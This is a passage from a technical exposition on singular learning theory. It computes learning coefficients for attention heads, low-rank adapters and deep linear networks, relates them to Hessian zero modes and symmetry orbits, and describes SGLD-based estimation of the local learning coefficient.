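The unit above contains the simplest rank-deficient product. Varadarajan and colleagues compute λ for a larger one, the query–key product of an attention head. They freeze the encoder of a graph transformer, a network that applies attention to the nodes of a graph, and train only the query matrix A and the key matrix B. Both matrices have D rows (the embedding dimension, written d in their paper) and h columns (the head width, written k). The attention scores depend only on C = ABᵀ, so the head has the h²-dimensional symmetry described earlier. A fixed teacher with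 product C* of rank r generates the labels, so the model can fit them exactly.

Their result needs an identifiability assumption, because the data may fail to reveal some changes in C. If node i has embedding xᵢ, a change ΔC alters the score between nodes i and j by xᵢᵀ ΔC xⱼ/√h. The softmax ignores any amount that it adds equally to all the scores for node i, so only the variation over j counts. To second order, the effect on K is half of

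Q(ΔC) = (1/h) E[Varⱼ(xᵢᵀ ΔC xⱼ)],

where the teacher's attention probabilities determine the variance over j, and the expectation runs over graphs and nodes i. The assumption is that Q(ΔC) ≥ α|ΔC|² for some α > 0 and every D × D matrix ΔC. They also require the teacher's attention probabilities to be positive and K to be analytic in C.

The assumption can fail in ordinary circumstances. If one coordinate of every embedding equals 1, as in a bias feature, changing only the corresponding column of C adds the same amount to every score for node i, so Q is zero for that change. If the entries of every embedding sum to zero, adding the same vector to every column of C leaves the scores unchanged, so Q is again zero. Varadarajan and colleagues say that one must verify the assumption for the data and encoder, because the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

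Under this assumption, K lies between two positive multiples of |ABᵀ − C*|² near a solution, so λ is the same as for matrix factorisation. If C* has rank h, the action is free, the quotient is regular, and

λ = (2Dh − h²)/2, with m = 1.

When r is smaller than h, A and B each have r nonzero columns and h − r zero columns in the balanced solution. Mixing the zero columns with one another leaves this solution unchanged, so its orbit has dimension only r(2h − r), as found earlier.

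To find the remaining directions, choose bases in which C* is zero outside its top-left r × r block. Divide a nearby C into blocks in the same way and define

R = C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹C₁₂.

This matrix, called the Schur complement, measures how far C is from having rank r, because the rank of C is r plus the rank of R. The entries of C₁₁, C₁₂, C₂₁ and R together are valid coordinates for C. Varadarajan and colleagues then slide A and B along the orbit until the top r rows of each are zero in the unused columns and the top-left r × r block of A has its original value. In the coordinates that remain, R is a product VS, where V has D − r rows and h − r columns and S has the transposed shape. Hence K is comparable to

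|u|² + |VS|²,

where u stands for the r(2D − r) deviations of C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₁ from their values in C*.

V and S do not enter the quadratic part of K, because the stabiliser contains the scalings that multiply V by t and divide S by t. Such a scaling would multiply a quadratic term in V alone by t² and one in S alone by 1/t², so invariance rules out both. Mixed quadratic terms could then make K negative, so they must vanish too. At the balanced solution, the quotient is therefore never regular when the product is rank-deficient, whatever the data.

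The coefficient is the sum of the two contributions. Varadarajan and colleagues obtain

λ = r(2D − r)/2 + [(D − r)(h − r) − ⌊(h − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 1 if h − r is even and 2 if it is odd.

For D = 4 and h = 2, the head has 16 weights and its symmetry group has dimension 4. At r = 1, there are seven coordinates in u, three in V, three in S and three along the orbit. Since V is a column and S is a row, |VS|² = |V|²|S|², and the rule for products gives a coefficient of 3/2 with multiplicity 2. Adding 7/2 for u gives λ = 5. The table compares λ with the two values found by subtracting a dimension from 16 and halving the result.

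| Teacher rank r | Orbit dimension | λ | m | Half of 16 minus the orbit dimension | Half of 16 minus the group dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

All three values agree at full rank. As the rank falls, subtracting the orbit dimension gives a larger number, while λ decreases. Subtracting the group dimension gives 6 at every rank, which is also too high below full rank.

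For the head with embedding dimension 512 and width 64, λ was 30,720 at full rank. With a teacher of rank 60, the formula gives λ = 29,822. Subtracting the orbit dimension from the parameter count and halving the result gives 30,728, and using the group dimension instead gives 30,720. These two estimates differ by only 8, but both are about 900 too high because they omit the reduction that comes from the product VS.

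Few trained heads are likely to have an exactly rank-deficient product, but the lower λ can still describe the volume at practical tolerances, as with a nearly zero target for a single neuron. Suppose D = 4, h = 2, the teacher's singular values are 1 and 0.01, and K is roughly |C − C*|². The teacher has rank 2, so λ = 6, but the volume scales roughly as it would for λ = 5 until the sample size is around 10,000.

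### Counting the solution set

At r = 0 in the table, the loss is comparable to |ABᵀ|² and the balanced solution is A = B = 0. There are many other solutions, because ABᵀ is zero whenever the rows of A are perpendicular to the rows of B. Varadarajan and colleagues don't compute λ at solutions with nonzero unused columns, but the same block calculation works there.

For D = 4 and h = 2, the possibilities, up to exchanging A and B, are:

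| Rank of A | Rank of B | Orbit dimension k | (16 − k)/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The group acts freely only in the last row, which has the largest λ. There, B = 0 and A has rank 2, so K is comparable to |B|² and λ is half the number of entries in B, or 8/2 = 4. The four orbit directions are only half of the eight directions in which A can vary.

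We can explain the value 3.5 by finding the codimension of the set of solutions where A and B both have rank 1. The 4 × 2 matrices of rank 1 form a set of dimension 5. Once A has rank 1, each of the four rows of B must lie on a fixed line, so B has four free parameters. These solutions therefore have dimension 9 in the 16-dimensional weight space, which gives codimension 7. The loss grows quadratically away from this part of the solution set, so λ = 7/2 there. Semicontinuity then gives λ ≤ 7/2 at the origin, and the exact formula shows that equality holds.

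The general version of this problem is reduced-rank regression, in which a linear map from N inputs to M outputs passes through h hidden units. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe determined its learning coefficient in 2005. Ferry and colleagues restate the result for a true map of rank r as a minimum over a whole number j:

λ = ½ min [r(M + N − r) + j(M − r) + (N − r − j)(h − r − j)],

with j between 0 and min(N, h) − r. The multiplicity is 2 if two values of j tie for the minimum and 1 otherwise.

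Each bracket is the codimension of one family of solutions. The term r(M + N − r) is the number of conditions needed to reproduce the true map's rank-r part. This leaves a pair of smaller matrices whose product must be zero. Requiring the matrix next to the inputs to have rank j imposes (N − r − j)(h − r − j) conditions. The other matrix must vanish on that matrix's j-dimensional image, which imposes j(M − r) more. So λ is half the codimension of the largest family, and is therefore a multiple of 1/2 even when the factors lose rank.

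For M = N = 4, h = 2 and r = 0, the brackets are 8, 7 and 8, so λ is half the minimum, 7/2. For r = 1, both brackets are 10, so λ = 5 and m = 2. The tie corresponds to two families of solutions, one in which A has rank 2 and one in which B does, and the balanced solution lies where they cross. Away from the crossing, for example where A has rank 2 and B has rank 1, the Hessian has rank 10, which equals the codimension, so λ = 5 and m = 1. The group acts freely there with k = 4, but the formula still gives the wrong value, (16 − 4)/2 = 6, so moving to a solution where the action is free doesn't restore it.

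Kurumadani approaches such models through the smooth points of the solution set, and recovers the known coefficient for a special case of reduced-rank regression.

### Low-rank adaptation

A low-rank adapter BA has the same symmetry as reduced-rank regression. Let h be the adapter's rank (the number of rows of A) and r the rank of the true update B₀A₀.

If r = h, Ferry and colleagues show that the pairs with BA = B₀A₀ form a single orbit, on which the group acts freely. The rows of A and A₀ are then bases of the same space, so exactly one invertible matrix g satisfies A = gA₀. The equation BA = B₀A₀ then forces B = B₀g⁻¹.

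If r is less than both h and the number of inputs, the solution set is no longer one orbit. Some solutions produce the update from r rows of A and the matching r columns of B, with the other columns of B set to zero. The other rows of A can then hold any numbers. The rank of A depends on those numbers, and the symmetry preserves it, so solutions where A has different ranks lie in different orbits.

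Ferry and colleagues pay particular attention to equal-rank points, where A, B and BA all have the same rank, as they do at the balanced query–key solutions. Multiplying the unused rows of A by t and dividing the matching zero columns of B by t leaves the product unchanged, and the weights approach an equal-rank point as t goes to 0. Every other solution has a similar scaling. By semicontinuity, λ at the limit is no larger than at the starting point. All equal-rank points with the same product lie on one orbit, so for each product it is enough to compute λ at one of them.

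But the data may not determine the product. To first order, an error S in the update changes the network's output on input x by the sum of the entrywise products of S and Φ(x). Here Φ(x) is the outer product of the output's gradient at the adapted layer and the layer's input. Ferry and colleagues assume that this linear approximation is exact, that the output is a single number, and that the model can represent the truth. If every nonzero S of rank at most h + r changes the output on some of the data, the reduced-rank regression formula applies. Otherwise other products, perhaps of a different rank, may fit just as well.

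In a 3 × 3 example with h = 2, the true update is zero except for a 1 in the top-left corner. Errors in a three-dimensional space don't affect the fit to the data, so the matrices that fit perfectly form a family with parameters s₁, s₂ and s₃. An adapter can produce only those with zero determinant. Since the determinant is −s₂s₃(1 + 2s₁), these matrices form three planes. The true update has rank 1 and lies where two of the planes meet, which gives λ = 3 and m = 2. All three planes meet at a matrix of rank 2, where λ = 3 and m = 3. The rank-2 matrix therefore determines the global pair (λ, m), although in this example only the multiplicity m differs from its value at the true update.

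In a simpler case, λ changes as well. Let h = 1, keep the same true update, and suppose the data constrain every entry except the top-left one. Then K is comparable to the sum of bᵢ²aⱼ² over the other eight entries. Near the true update, where a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other four weights are zero, K is comparable to a₂² + a₃² + b₂² + b₃², so λ = 2. The zero update fits the data equally well. Near a point where A = 0 and every entry of B is nonzero, K is comparable to |A|², so λ = 3/2. This is the global coefficient, and it occurs where the product has rank 0, although the true update has rank 1.

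Ferry and colleagues' experiments suggest that low-rank errors undetectable from the data matter in practice. They applied rank-8 adapters to one 768 × 768 projection at a time in the language model RoBERTa. If every low-rank error were detectable from the data and the true update had rank 8, λ would be 8(1536 − 8)/2 = 6112. With 512 training examples, however, the Fisher information matrix has rank at most 512, and all their sampling estimates of λ were below half its rank, and therefore below 256.

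A synthetic regression built from a frozen ReLU network used rank-8 adapters to learn a true update of rank 1. The estimates of λ were far above the contribution from the quadratic directions alone, but below the reduced-rank regression value. The higher-order product therefore contributes substantially to λ, but less than it would if every error were detectable from the data.

### Longer products

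A deep linear network has L layers of weights and no activation functions, so it multiplies its input by a product of L matrices. One might expect its learning coefficient λ to be a fraction with a large denominator when L is large. For example, with a zero target and one unit per layer, the loss is (w₁w₂⋯w_L)². Setting every weight to t gives t^(2L), which suggests λ = 1/(2L).

But the equal weights form only a line. The formula for monomials gives each weight a ratio of 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = L at the origin. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) attributes this value to the crossing of L hyperplanes, one for each weight, and recovers it numerically for depths two to five.

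This holds only if the weights are independent. Three separate factors give the loss (abc)², with λ = 1/2. Setting c = b changes the loss to a²b⁴, which is the loss of a neuron with a squared activation, and λ becomes 1/4. The coefficient 1/(2r) that Graziani finds for activation degree r arises the same way, because the incoming weight appears r times as a factor in the output. In a deep linear network, each weight appears at most once in each term of the product.

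Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the exact coefficient for any number of layers. Suppose the true map has rank r. Subtract r from the width of every layer, including the input and output, to get the excess widths. Select the ℓ + 1 smallest excess widths, with ℓ chosen so that their sum T is at least ℓ times each selected width and less than ℓ times each of the others. Write T = (M − 1)ℓ + a, where M is a whole number and a is between 1 and ℓ. Then

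λ = [r(inputs + outputs) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + T²/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

where Q is the sum of the squares of the selected excess widths, and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1. If some excess width is zero, only the part with r remains and m = 1.

Take three 2 × 2 matrices whose product should be zero. There are 12 weights, and the four excess widths are all 2. Their sum is 8, which is at least 3 × 2, so we select all four and ℓ = 3. Since 8 = 2 × 3 + 2, we have a = 2. The formula gives

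λ = 2/12 + 64/12 − 16/4 = 3/2, with m = 3.

We can check λ by counting conditions. The product W₃W₂W₁ can vanish when W₁ and W₃ have rank 1 and W₂ maps the image of W₁ into the kernel of W₃. Each rank condition requires one determinant to be zero, and the condition on W₂ adds one more equation, so this family has codimension 3. Two other families, in which two neighbouring matrices have rank 1 and their product is zero, also have codimension 3. Setting an entire matrix to zero imposes four conditions. Half the smallest codimension is 3/2, which matches the earlier value of λ.

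The hidden symmetry group of this network has dimension 8, because each of the two hidden spaces has its own invertible 2 × 2 matrix. If the target has rank 2, the group acts freely and λ = (12 − 8)/2 = 2. If the target has rank 1, λ is still 2 but m = 3. The rank-1 part of the target contributes 3/2 to λ, and the remaining product of three scalars contributes 1/2. At the all-zero solution for a zero target, the orbit has dimension 0, so the orbit count would give λ = 6 instead of the correct 3/2.

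Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that Aoyagi's coefficient equals half the codimension of the solution set. The global λ of a deep linear network is therefore a multiple of 1/2 for every depth, choice of widths and representable target. However, their formula for m omits the final 1. For the loss a²b², it gives m = 1, but the direct volume calculation gives m = 2.

They also find that adding layers sometimes leaves λ unchanged. If every layer has width w and the target is zero, the codimension is w(w + 1)/2 once there are at least w matrices. With width 10, λ is 27.5 for any network of ten or more matrices. A target of rank 10 gives λ = 50 at any depth, because the map has 100 entries and the symmetries of the hidden layers account for all the other weights.

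Biases add a symmetry that stays free even when the matrices lose rank. Changing a hidden layer's bias shifts the output by a constant vector, and changing the output bias can cancel that shift. Aoyagi shows that including biases in every layer therefore adds only half the number of outputs to λ. For three 2 × 2 matrices with six biases and a zero target, λ rises from 3/2 to 5/2. The four hidden biases add nothing to λ, which is consistent with the half-per-dimension rule, even though that rule fails for the matrices in the same network.

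The global coefficient describes only the most singular solutions. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains how to compute the local coefficient at any solution of a deep linear network from the ranks of the matrices and of all products of consecutive matrices. These exact values make deep linear networks useful for testing estimators. But the paper warns against extrapolating from these tests to other models, because in general half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the neuron with loss a²b⁴ has a bound of 1/2 but λ = 1/4.

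## Orbit directions as zero modes of the Hessian

Half the codimension of the solution set is an upper bound on λ. Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound, and computing it takes only second derivatives at one weight setting. At a solution, every direction along the k-dimensional orbit is a zero mode, so the Hessian has at least k independent zero modes. If it has exactly k, the quotient is regular and λ = (d − k)/2. Applying this test to a trained network requires deciding which small eigenvalues count as zero and which zero modes come from the symmetry.

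### Differentiating the invariance twice

Let ξ(w) be the infinitesimal direction in which a symmetry moves w. As we saw earlier, the gradient of K is perpendicular to ξ:

∇K(w) · ξ(w) = 0.

This holds at every w, so we can differentiate it with respect to w. The product rule gives one term with the derivatives of ∇K, which form the Hessian H, and one with the derivatives of ξ:

Hξ = −(Dξ)ᵀ∇K,

where Dξ is the matrix of first derivatives of ξ. At a solution the gradient is zero, so Hξ = 0.

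*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives both identities for any differentiable symmetry and applies them to three families of symmetries. Its example of scaling is batch normalisation, which divides a unit's input by its standard deviation over a batch of data, so the overall size of the incoming weights has no effect.

| Symmetry | Example | ξ | Hξ |
|---|---|---|---|
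| Translation | Softmax biases | (1, …, 1) | 0 |
| Scaling | Weights w before batch normalisation | w | −∇K in the entries of w |
| Rescaling | ReLU unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v | (u, −v) | −∇K in the entries of u, +∇K in those of v |

A translation direction is a zero mode at every weight setting. The other two are zero modes only where the gradient with respect to their weights is zero. If the symmetry comes from the architecture, the identities also hold for the training loss on any dataset.

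When training stops short of a critical point, the curvature in an orbit direction depends on how the orbit bends. Multiplying the second identity by ξ gives

ξᵀHξ = −∇K · (Dξ)ξ,

and (Dξ)ξ is the rate at which ξ changes along the orbit. A straight line in the direction ξ leaves a curved orbit, and where the gradient is not zero, leaving the orbit can change the loss. For K = (ab − 1)² and ξ = (a, −b), the right-hand side is −4ab(ab − 1). Near a solution this is positive if ab is slightly too small and negative if ab is slightly too large. At a = b = 0.99 the Hessian has eigenvalues 3.88 and 0.040, and at a = b = 1.01 it has eigenvalues 4.12 and −0.040.

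The loss at these two points is only about 0.0004. On the line a = b, the smaller eigenvalue has size 2√K, so reducing the loss a hundredfold reduces this spurious curvature only tenfold.

Scaling symmetries behave differently because their orbits are straight. The curvature wᵀHw is zero everywhere, but Hw is zero only where the gradient is zero. If H had no negative eigenvalues, wᵀHw = 0 would imply Hw = 0, so the Hessian of a network with batch normalisation has a negative eigenvalue wherever the gradient with respect to w is nonzero.

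One remedy is to change the loss so that the trained weights are exactly at a minimum. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) defines a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. This loss is zero at the trained weights however poorly they fit the data, so every symmetry that preserves the network's outputs gives exact zero modes there. For the two-weight model stopped at a = b = 0.99, the behavioural loss is (ab − 0.9801)², and its Hessian there has an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

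The Fisher information matrix also avoids the problem. It is built from first derivatives of the model's predictions, and at a realisable solution it equals the Hessian of K. Moving in an orbit direction changes no prediction to first order, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction at every weight setting. Varadarajan and colleagues point this out for the query–key symmetry.

### The eigenvalues of (ab − 1)² along its orbit

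At a solution of the two-weight model, where ab = 1, the Hessian has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). It sends (a, −b) to zero and multiplies (b, a) by 2(a² + b²).

| Solution (a, b) | Eigenvalues | Rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 and 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1/2) | 0 and 8.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (10, 1/10) | 0 and 200.02 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Hessian's rank stays constant along the orbit because each group element is an invertible change of coordinates. A rotation also preserves the eigenvalues, but a transformation that stretches some weights and shrinks others usually changes them.

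This is a problem for measures of flatness such as the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which researchers have used to explain why some solutions generalise better than others. Both measures are fifty times as large at (10, 1/10) as at (1, 1), although the two networks compute the same function. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proposes the local learning coefficient as a coordinate-independent notion of flatness. But the coefficient does not measure curvature, which still matters for training. Gradient descent is stable near (1, 1) for learning rates below 0.5, but near (10, 1/10) the limit is about 0.01.

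The initial weights can determine the final curvature. Kunin and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of the two groups of weights in a rescaling symmetry. In this model, that difference is a² − b². If it equals c at the start and the flow reaches a solution, the nonzero eigenvalue there is 2√(c² + 4). A run that starts at (3, 0.1) ends with an eigenvalue of about 18.4, and one that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends with 4. Finite learning rates and weight decay break the conservation law.

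Dong and Cheng measure curvature on the quotient, defining distance by the change in the network's predictions. In the two-weight model, the quotient coordinate is p = ab, the loss is (p − 1)², and the curvature is 2 at every solution. This curvature doesn't depend on the representation, but it can't rank two exact fits by flatness, because for squared loss at an exact fit, the Hessian is a fixed multiple of the metric if the quotient is regular.

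### Counting zero modes

Let s again be the rank of the Hessian at a solution, so that there are d − s zero modes. Of these, k are orbit directions, and the excess is

e = d − s − k.

When e = 0, the quotient is regular. Otherwise, the excess comes from directions in which the loss grows more slowly than quadratically, directions that are flat for a reason other than the named symmetry, or both.

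The query–key product with embedding dimension 4, head width 2 and a teacher of rank 1 has 16 weights. At the balanced solution, we can choose coordinates in which the query matrix A and the key matrix B are both zero except for their top-left entries. To first order, changing the weights changes the product ABᵀ by (ΔA)Bᵀ + A(ΔB)ᵀ, which can be nonzero only in the seven entries of the first row and first column. The Hessian therefore has rank 7 and nine zero modes.

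Three of the nine zero modes are orbit directions. One raises the top-left entry of A while lowering that of B, another changes the top-right entry of A, and the third changes the top-right entry of B. The other six each change one of the lower three entries in the second column of A or B. These are the entries of the matrices V and S in the earlier calculation.

The loss stays exactly zero if only V changes, because S is zero, and likewise if only S changes. If both change by order t, their product is of order t² and the loss is of order t⁴. This interaction does not appear in the Hessian, and varying the six coordinates one at a time would miss it too.

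The excess can also consist entirely of flat directions. For the three squared units, the excess is 3 if we count only rescalings, and it falls to zero when we also count the rotations that mix the units.

Bushnaq and colleagues identify other sources of flat directions, including linear dependence among a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has five units whose activations span only three dimensions over the data, and it feeds four units in the next layer. Adding a vector perpendicular to all the activations to the incoming weights of any of those four units leaves that unit's input unchanged. This gives at least 2 × 4 = 8 flat directions, none of which has to come from a symmetry of the architecture.

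### Why half the rank is only a lower bound

By the splitting lemma, λ is s/2 plus the coefficient of the residual part. That coefficient is never negative, so λ ≥ s/2. Muta and Imaizumi prove this for any analytic loss at any local minimum, even if the model cannot represent the truth.

Combined with the earlier bound λ ≤ (d − k + s)/4, this gives

s/2 ≤ λ ≤ s/2 + e/4.

So the Hessian determines λ exactly only if the excess is zero, and otherwise confines it to an interval of length e/4.

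Muta and Imaizumi compare three solutions to the problem of factoring a rank-1 matrix into a 10 × 2 matrix U and a 2 × 3 matrix V. The table adds the orbit dimensions and two earlier examples.

| Solution | d | Zero modes | k | e | s/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² at (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| U of rank 2, V of rank 1 | 26 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| U of rank 1, V of rank 2 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
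| U and V both of rank 1 | 26 | 14 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Query–key product, teacher of rank 1 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |

When U has rank 2 and V has rank 1, all eight excess directions are exactly flat. The second row of V is zero, so the ten entries in the second column of U can take any values, and the orbit accounts for only two of these ten directions. When both matrices have rank 1, the product of nine excess directions in U with two in V raises λ from 6 to 7. The first solution has a large excess and λ = s/2, so a large excess does not by itself mean that λ differs from half the Hessian's rank.

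The amount by which λ exceeds s/2 depends on how the loss grows in the excess directions. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives a formula for models without a symmetry, where k = 0. Suppose that the e excess variables first affect the log-likelihood ratio at order p. If the terms of order p are nonzero in every direction, and no combination of the first-order effects of the other s variables can cancel them, then

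λ = ½(s + e/p).

Each variable with a first-order effect counts as one parameter, and each of the others counts as 1/p of a parameter. λ is at the top of the interval when p = 2 and approaches s/2 as p grows. For the binomial mixture with the mixing weight fixed at 1/2, s = 1, e = 1 and p = 2, so the formula gives the earlier value of 3/4, whereas half the rank is 1/2.

### Which eigenvalues count as zero

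On a computer, exact zero modes appear as small eigenvalues, and real networks often have no clear gap between small and large ones. Muta and Imaizumi built small networks with GELU activations (a smooth relative of ReLU) whose weights made the output exactly zero. The eigenvalues decayed gradually, so the rank was hard to determine.

A fixed eigenvalue cutoff can also give different counts of zero modes at different points of one orbit. Consider a linear unit with two inputs that computes v(u·x), with loss |vu − c|² for a target vector c of length 1. The Hessian at a solution has eigenvalues 0, 2v² and 2(v² + |u|²). At v = 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and 4. Rescaling the unit to v = 0.01 changes them to 0.0002 and about 20,000. A cutoff of 0.001 would give one zero mode at the first solution and two at the second, although the Hessian has rank 2 at both.

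Even a correctly measured nonzero eigenvalue may be too small to affect how the volume scales at a given tolerance ε. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with small c. Its Hessian at w = 0 is 2c², so the rank is 1 and λ = 1/2. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c. If ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the volume scales as ε^(1/4), as if the quadratic term were absent. With c = 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.02 and the scaling changes near ε = 10⁻⁴.

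Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define an effective parameter count at each tolerance as twice the local slope of log V(ε) against log ε for the behavioural loss. They call the choice of tolerance an open problem, but suggest one comparable to the variation among networks trained on the same task from different random seeds, if several are available.

David MacKay's older measure replaces the hard cutoff with a gradual one. Each eigenvalue h contributes h/(h + δ) to the effective dimension, so eigenvalues much larger than δ contribute almost 1 and those much smaller contribute almost 0. The sum never exceeds the rank, but one must again choose the scale δ.

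Muta and Imaizumi suggest using an estimate of 2λ to choose the eigenvalue cutoff, since the Hessian's rank cannot exceed 2λ. In their GELU networks, 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. Their results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the bound, and they attribute this to ReLU not being analytic at zero. A cutoff chosen this way can't provide an independent check on the estimate of λ.

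A small dataset creates zero modes that do not come from symmetry. For squared loss at an exact fit, the Hessian is a sum of one rank-one matrix per output per example, so its rank is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. Linear regression with ten weights and six examples has at least four zero modes, even though the model has no symmetry. Adding examples can remove these zero modes, but not those that come from a symmetry of the architecture. A zero mode that remains after adding data is not necessarily an orbit direction, since directions such as the six in the query–key example also remain.

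### Telling orbit directions from other dead directions

When we know the symmetry, we need only linear algebra to compute its infinitesimal directions at w* and remove their span from the kernel of the Hessian, which leaves e directions to explain. This method cannot detect a symmetry we haven't listed, such as the mixing of squared units.

In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar tries to separate the two kinds of direction by measurement. The first step is to pick a candidate dead direction u, usually from the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrices of a layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs. The second is to evaluate uᵀF(w* + tu)u, where F is the Fisher matrix, for 16 values of t between 0.01 and 0.5. If the outputs change as t^p, the loss grows as t^(2p). The derivative of the outputs changes as t^(p−1), so uᵀFu grows as t^(2(p−1)). Its slope on a log–log plot is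 therefore 2(p−1), which gives p.

| Slope | Size compared with an ordinary direction | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | similar | ordinary quadratic direction |
| 0 | several orders of magnitude smaller | symmetry |
| 2(p − 1), with p at least 2 | similar | higher-order direction |
| 2 | several orders of magnitude smaller | symmetry with curved orbits |

The slopes matched theory in cases where Shirodkar knew the answer. A dead unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, should have order 2 with GELU and 3 with squared ReLU, because the output is the product of an outgoing weight and the activation. The scan recovered both values in constructed networks. In vision transformers trained from scratch, the average slopes were 2.02 and 2.03 for GELU at two strengths of weight decay, and 3.00 for squared ReLU. Deep linear networks with three, four and five layers gave 3.00, 4.02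 and 5.07.

A fine-tuned copy of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, had no dead units, but it did have symmetry directions. Rotating the queries and keys of an attention head together gave a slope of 2 and a Fisher value about a million times smaller than in an ordinary direction. Another direction came from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations, so one weighted sum of its outputs is the same for every input. The Fisher value in this direction was at least ten thousand times smaller than in an ordinary one. It was not zero, because changing the next layer's weights along this direction shifts that layer's output by a constant. If that layer has a bias, an opposite change in the bias cancels the shift and makes the symmetry exact.

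The slope of 2 for rotations arises because the scan follows a straight line while the orbit curves. Likewise, in the two-weight model, moving a distance t from (1, 1) along the tangent direction (1, −1)/√2 gives ab = 1 − t²/2. The output therefore changes as t², as it would in a genuine quartic direction.

The size of the Fisher value is inconclusive in this model. With unit noise, the value along the tangent is t², which reaches 0.25 at the end of the scan. This is one eighth of the value in the ordinary direction at (1, 1), which is 2. At the solution a = b = R for a target product of R², the ratio is t²/(2R²), so it is tiny only if t is much smaller than R. When we know the symmetry, moving along the curved orbit is a more reliable test because the output does not change at all there.

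A flat scan does not prove a symmetry either. Shirodkar classifies changing only the incoming or only the outgoing weights of a dead unit as a symmetry direction. The output stays constant, but rescaling does not move a unit whose weights are all zero, so these directions are not tangent to its orbit. Counting them would make k too large. In the query–key example, a scan that changed only V would be flat, whereas changing V and S together would give order 2.

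The method also depends on nominating the right direction. In one transformer block with GELU activations, the dead direction was not aligned with any single weight coordinate. A scan along a coordinate gave an order of 1.26, while a scan along the nominated direction gave 1.95, close to the correct value of 2. Neither random sampling nor the bottom of the Fisher spectrum is a good way to find higher-order directions, because a random direction almost always looks ordinary and the bottom of the spectrum consists mainly of symmetry directions. Shirodkar's detectors cover a limited list of structures and leave any dead direction outside that list unclassified.

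## What orbit directions do in Langevin sampling estimates

Langevin sampling can estimate λ without an eigenvalue cutoff or a list of symmetries. It moves all the weights at random near a solution, favouring low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average. Moving along an orbit leaves the loss unchanged, so an exact orbit direction adds nothing to the estimate, while each well-constrained direction adds about 1/2. When the quotient is regular, the estimate approaches (d − k)/2. Most errors come from non-orbit directions, but a chain that travels far along an orbit can reach weights where the loss is too steep for the step size, or come close to a more singular solution.

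### The estimator

Suppose we draw weights near w* with probability density proportional to e^(−tK(w)). For large t, the normalising constant Z(t) = ∫ e^(−tK(w)) dw behaves like C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1), as in the free energy calculation. The average of K under this density is −d log Z/dt, which is about λ/t, so t times the average is about λ.

Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimator by setting t = nβ, using the training loss Lₙ in place of the population loss, and adding a penalty that keeps the weights near w*:

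λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The expectation is over the density proportional to exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

At inverse temperature β = 1, the random difference between Lₙ and L would affect the sampled weights about as much as K does. A smaller β spreads the samples to weights with higher loss, where K matters more than this difference. The remaining random error in λ̂ is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), or about 2 when λ = 100 and n is a million.

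In practice, w* usually comes from training on the same data, and Lau and colleagues worry about using the dataset twice. Reusing the data does no harm in linear regression with known noise. With exact sampling and a negligible penalty, λ̂ equals the correct value, d/2, at the weights that minimise Lₙ. At the true weights, it averages (d/2)(1 − β), which is 7% too low for a million samples.

The penalty replaces the small ball in the definition of the local coefficient but, unlike the ball, gives some probability to every other solution, however distant. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to the local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

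Some condition is necessary. The loss x²(x − 1)⁴ has λ = 1/2 at x = 0 and λ = 1/4 at x = 1. With w* = 0, nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, the region around 1 has about six times the probability of the region around 0, so exact sampling would give an estimate of about 0.3. A real chain started at 0 would give about 1/2, because the loss rises to 0.022 between the two solutions. The chain would practically never cross the resulting barrier of about 220 (0.022 × nβ), whereas there is no such barrier along an orbit.

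### The sampling update

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples approximately. The chain starts at w* and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples and compute g, the gradient of the average loss on the batch.
2. Multiply g by nβ and add γ(w − w*), the gradient of the penalty.
3. Move the weights by −η/2 times the result, where η is the step size.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.

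In one line, with ξ a vector of independent standard normal numbers,

w ← w − (η/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ.

After discarding an initial stretch called the burn-in, one averages the recorded losses and subtracts the loss at w*. Step 1 already computes a loss for each batch, so the average needs no extra computation.

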